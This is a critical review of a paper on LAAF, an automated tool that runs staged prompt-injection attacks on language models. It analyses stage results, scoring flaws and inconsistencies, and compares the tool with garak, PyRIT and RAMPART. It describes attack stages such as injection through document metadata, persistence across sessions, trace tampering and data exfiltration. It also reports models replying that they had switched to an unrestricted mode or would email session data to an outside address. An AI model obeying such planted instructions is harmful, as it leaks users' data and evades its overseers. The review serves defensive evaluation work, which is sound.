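The system prompts also affected how easily the stages fell.

| Stage | What the system prompt told the target | Models broken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | To be a helpful, accurate assistant | 4 |
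| Injection | To follow formatting requirements in document metadata | 4 |
| Trigger execution | To apply standing instructions from its memory | 5 |
| Persistence | That its documents, tools, role and permissions from the last session were back | 5 |
| Evasion | To refuse policy violations and not follow directives in retrieved content | 2 |
| Trace tampering | That an audit trail recorded its actions, and to report anomalous instructions | 5 |

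At the injection and trigger stages, the developer's prompt included an instruction to obey text in the places where an attacker would hide instructions. Some real applications contain prompts like these, and finding them is useful. But a model is not obviously at fault for following a formatting rule in a document's metadata after its developer has told it to.

The evasion stage was the only one that most models resisted, and the only one whose prompt included a warning about instructions in retrieved content. Atta and colleagues suggest that evasion payloads triggered filters on the models' output. The warning is a simpler explanation, which they could test by adding it to the other five prompts.

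LAAF applies the same success rule at every stage, so the stage names describe the setting more than the result. An attack could break the persistence stage without anything persisting, or the trace-tampering stage without altering a log. The attack also didn't have to complete the stages in sequence. With Claude 3 Haiku, it failed all 100 attempts at the reconnaissance stage, then broke the injection stage on the first attempt. The 83% therefore combines separate stage results and doesn't estimate how often an attacker would complete all six.

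### Phrases as proof

The response analyser searches the model's reply for phrases and other patterns. It counts the attack as successful if the model says it will carry out the instruction, accepts the attacker's claimed authority or appears to leak data. A refusal phrase anywhere in the reply overrides these signs, so the analyser will miss a model that refuses and then complies.

It can also count successes that never happened. At the persistence stage, Gemini replied that it would use the email tool to send a session summary to an outside address. Atta and colleagues treat this as confirmation of a tool call, but they describe no working email tool in the test. Llama's example at the injection stage is weaker evidence, since its reply only stated that it had switched to an unrestricted mode. Claude's example is more convincing because its reply contained a link with encoded session data,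 so the reply itself could have carried data to the attacker.

One of the leak patterns is a long string in a common encoding. Nine of the 25 winning payloads used that encoding, so a reply that merely quoted the payload could have been scored as a leak if it contained no recognised refusal phrase. Atta and colleagues stored all the replies, so someone could check how often this happened, but they report no such check by human reviewers and no error rate for the analyser.

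### Whether seeding and mutation helped

The tool's attacks on Gemini succeeded at every stage within two attempts, for a total of nine attempts. The first stage succeeded on the second attempt, even though the tool had no earlier successful payload to build on. A tool that sent unrelated payloads might have done just as well, because there were hardly any failures to learn from.

The other models took longer, and their results allow a rough check. In the main run, 20 of the 30 stages came directly after a broken stage, so LAAF had a newly successful attack to start from. Of the other ten, five were first stages and five followed a stage that LAAF had failed to break.

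| | Stages | Broken | Average attempts when broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stage broken | 20 | 16 (80%) | 6 |
| No winner from the previous stage | 10 | 9 (90%) | 34 |

The difference in attempts remains large without Gemini (8 against 38), but it is weaker evidence for seeding than it appears because the two groups contain different models. Attacks on a weak model succeed at every stage, so it always supplies a seed, which a stronger model often doesn't. GPT-4o mini accounts for three of the nine broken stages in the second row and only one of the sixteen in the first. Most of the seeded successes also came at stages where the system prompt encouraged the model to trust documents or earlier sessions.

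In 10 of the 16 seeded successes, the winning payload came from a different category of technique than its seed, which suggests that seeds may not account for most of the successes. Some of these winners may still descend from the seed, because mutation can add a new disguise. Others may be the unrelated payloads that LAAF mixes in. The paper doesn't separate the two, and there were no runs without seeding.

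### The manual baseline

Atta and colleagues compare LAAF with the 1,700 structured tests in their earlier LPCI study. Those tests had an overall failure rate of 43%, ranging from 15% for ChatGPT to 71% for Gemini. LAAF's 83% is the share of stages that failed at least once in up to 100 attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 43%, which is the share of individual tests that failed.

Comparing a success rate per attempt with a success rate per stage is misleading. If each attempt against ChatGPT had an independent 15% chance of success, 100 attempts would break a stage practically every time, but LAAF broke four of ChatGPT's six stages. LAAF succeeded in 25 of 903 attempts, or 2.8%, which is far below the rate in the manual tests. That comparison isn't fair either, because LAAF stopped attacking a stage as soon as it succeeded and spent most of its attempts on the hardest stages.

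The models also differed. The paper lists the baseline's Gemini model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas LAAF attacked the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Atta and colleagues acknowledge the differences in method, budget and model version and describe the comparison as directional evidence only. Yet they report in the abstract that LAAF was more efficient than random testing with single techniques, which they never ran.

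### Where the text and the tables disagree

Atta and colleagues write that exfiltration techniques account for 10 of the 25 broken stages. Their table of winning techniques shows six.

| Category | Winning payloads (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Encoding | 13 |
| Exfiltration | 6 |
| Semantic | 3 |
| Trigger/timing | 3 |
| Structural | 0 |
| Layered | 0 |

The last row matters more than the miscount. The abstract ranks layered techniques as one of the two most effective categories, but none won a stage in the main run. Layered techniques make up 5 of the 49, so if they were average and LAAF had tried every technique equally often, they would have won two or three stages. The ranking comes from a chart that Atta and colleagues label as indicative estimates based on winning techniques. The other two runs may have had layered winners, but the paper doesn't list the winning techniques for those runs.

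The claim that semantic techniques beat encoding on well-defended models has a similar problem. Claude and GPT-4o mini were the hardest models to break in the main run. Attacks on them succeeded at eight stages, five with exfiltration techniques, two with encoding and one with a semantic technique. One of the exfiltration successes used a compliance pretext and could arguably count as semantic, but that would only tie semantic techniques with encoding. The two semantic successes that the paper singles out as decisive were against Llama and Mixtral.

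The paper also gives conflicting accounts of GPT-4o mini's first stage. According to the text, the stage survived in the main run and fell in the other two, after 33 and 39 attempts, but two tables show it falling after 33 attempts in the main run. Atta and colleagues use this case to argue that a surviving stage might have fallen with more attempts. The argument still holds, since the number of stages GPT-4o mini lost changed from run to run, but this example can't support it while the text and tables disagree.

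If the text is right about this stage, LAAF broke 24 stages in the main run, not 25. The tables are more likely to be right, because another passage lists injection and evasion as the only stages GPT-4o mini survived. Even so, such errors make the paper a poor basis for deciding which techniques to defend against first.

### What a controlled test would need

Atta and colleagues propose a comparison in which LAAF uses single techniques without its mutation loop, with the same models, stages and number of attempts. That would help, but it would still combine several effects. To separate them, a tester could run four versions:

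| Version | Techniques | Revises failed payloads | Seeds the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | No | No |
| B | All 49 | No | No |
| C | All 49 | Yes | No |
| D | All 49 | Yes | Yes |

Comparing A with B would show the value of variety, comparing B with C the value of revision, and comparing C with D the value of seeding. Each version would have to attack every stage of every model, including the stages after a failure, so that weak models weren't concentrated in one group.

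Thirty stages per version would be too few to tell a true rate of 83% from one of 70%. At the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, that takes about 160 independent stage tests per version, or more than five full runs. Repeated tests on the same five models also provide less information than independent ones. Comparing the number of attempts would be more sensitive, as long as the tester recorded a surviving stage as "more than 100" and didn't drop it from the average.

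The agents would also need working memory, retrieval and tools, and each stage would need its own success rule. Persistence would succeed if the instruction came back in a later session, and trace tampering would succeed if a log had changed. The tester would need to run complete chains from a clean start. Atta and colleagues say their highest priority for future work is a test on a real retrieval or memory system.

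### garak and PyRIT

Atta and colleagues say LAAF fills a gap left by two better-known open-source tools, garak and PyRIT. They say that garak does not model persistent memory or triggers that fire in a later session, and that PyRIT treats the turns of a conversation as independent. The two tools' current documentation supports only part of this.

garak is a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, while separate detectors check the responses. The probes include static and adaptive attacks, and the target can be anything from a bare model to a complete application with tools.

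One of these probes, Agent Breaker, attacks agents that use tools. According to garak's documentation, an attacker model studies each tool's description, looks for ways to misuse the tool and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model reads all the previous attempts and tries again. This goes well beyond the "surface-level" testing that Atta and colleagues attribute to garak. However, the probe is off by default, so a standard scan won't include it.

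Agent Breaker starts a new conversation for every attempt. It can learn from failures, but it isn't designed to plant something in one session and exploit it in another, so the description in LAAF's paper still seems right on this point. The probe's verdicts also depend on a judge model's reading of the agent's reply, and garak's detector can count partial success as success if the judge is confident enough. The probe might therefore wrongly record a success when an agent only claims to have used a tool, and so might LAAF.

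The claim about independent turns doesn't fit the current version of PyRIT, which comes from Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes attacks in which an attacker model writes each prompt in response to the target's last reply, and one in which it backs up after a refusal and tries another approach. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) cites 2024 articles for the same ability, so the claim was probably out of date when LAAF appeared. Atta and colleagues' narrower claim, that PyRIT doesn't pass a successful payload from one lifecycle stage to the next, is better supported, because the documentation doesn't describe that feature.

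The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found a more serious gap when it evaluated PyRIT, which could judge what a model wrote about using a tool but could not observe the tool call or track an agent's internal state. The alliance recommended adding tests for LPCI-style attacks. This gives LAAF's purpose some outside support, though not fully independent support, because the alliance has published articles by Atta on LPCI.

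The evaluation is out of date. It stored results in a DuckDB database, while Microsoft's current guide lists SQLite and Azure SQL, and it tested GPT-4, a very old model. The alliance does not explain how it calculated its figure of 40% for PyRIT's support for testing whole agents. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now lists complete applications as possible targets, which the tool can reach through a web connection or an automated browser.

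PyRIT can also deliver an attack indirectly. In Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow*, an attacker uploads a file containing hostile instructions, and an AI system later reads the file to summarise it. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* demonstrates a similar attack on a recruitment system that retrieves CVs. Both examples include the delivery step that LAAF's test left out.

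In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT and addresses the problem of unseen tool calls. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that PyRIT is for security researchers examining a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. The engineers write safety tests alongside their code and rerun them after every change, so that a weakness found once doesn't return unnoticed.

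Microsoft's *XPIA* describes how RAMPART tests for indirect injection. RAMPART plants a payload in a source the agent reads, sends a harmless request that leads the agent to read it, checks the tool calls and then removes the payload. If the connection exposes only the agent's text and RAMPART detects no tool calls, it changes a "safe" result to "undetermined". LAAF could not distinguish between these two results in its published test, because every verdict was based on text.

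RAMPART can repeat a test, since an agent may resist an attack once and fall for it the next time. An example in the documentation uses five runs and requires at least 80% of them to be safe. This is lenient, since an agent that obeys the attacker in 30% of runs would still pass 53% of the time (0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴).

| Tool | What it learns from a failure | How the published tests deliver the payload | Evidence of success |
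|---|---|---|---|
| LAAF | That the payload failed | Directly to the model | Patterns in the reply |
| garak's Agent Breaker | The agent's reply | In conversation with the agent | A judge's reading of the reply |
| PyRIT | The target's reply | In conversation, or in a file the target reads | A scorer's reading of the reply |
| RAMPART | Optional, through an adaptive conversation | In a source the agent reads | Tool calls, side effects and the reply |

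LAAF is the only one of the four built around a sequence of attack stages. RAMPART's tests are probably closer to what a team needs if it wants to know whether its own agent will act on a planted instruction, even though they are not designed to follow an attack through six stages.

### Releasing an attack tool

Atta and colleagues released LAAF under an open-source licence with no technical restriction on who can use it. They foresee three kinds of misuse. Someone could scan other companies' models without permission to find ones worth exploiting, use the list of techniques as a guide to carrying out attacks, or run the whole tool as an automated campaign against a service they don't own. They consider the last the most worrying, because it takes no expertise beyond running the tool.

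Atta and colleagues argue that some obstacles to misuse remain. A user needs an access key from a model provider, which leaves a record, and has to name a target because the tool doesn't search for one. The tool also limits how fast it sends requests. These measures might deter a careless user, which is all the researchers claim. A determined user could use a stolen key or remove the speed limit from the code.

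A reviewer questioned the decision to publish the semantic techniques and one hidden-trigger technique in full. Atta and colleagues reply that the semantic ideas were already public and that they describe the hidden trigger without a working implementation. They also give defenders material, including the analyser's patterns and recommendations for each stage. They argue that demonstrating an attack is necessary to motivate defences, and that secrecy would harm defenders more than attackers.

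This is a reasonable defence of publishing the list, but it applies much less to the automation, which makes the third kind of misuse possible. Someone with only a list of known techniques still has to turn them into working attacks, and LAAF does that for anyone who downloads it.

Microsoft gives a different reason for releasing RAMPART. An injection that works on one system often works on another with small changes, but the lessons tend to stay in private reports on individual products. Open tests share those lessons with other developers. The similarity between systems also helps attackers. RAMPART seems the easier of the two releases to justify, because its tests require developers to connect their own agent and specify which actions would be unsafe. It can still generate payloads, however. OpenAI, by contrast, kept GPT-Red internal.

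LAAF's results don't show that the tool can break a current agent with real memory, so the immediate danger of releasing it may be modest, and its benefit to defenders is unproven. Atta and colleagues ask users who find a weakness in a deployed product to tell its provider before publishing, but they don't say whether they told the makers of the five models they tested.
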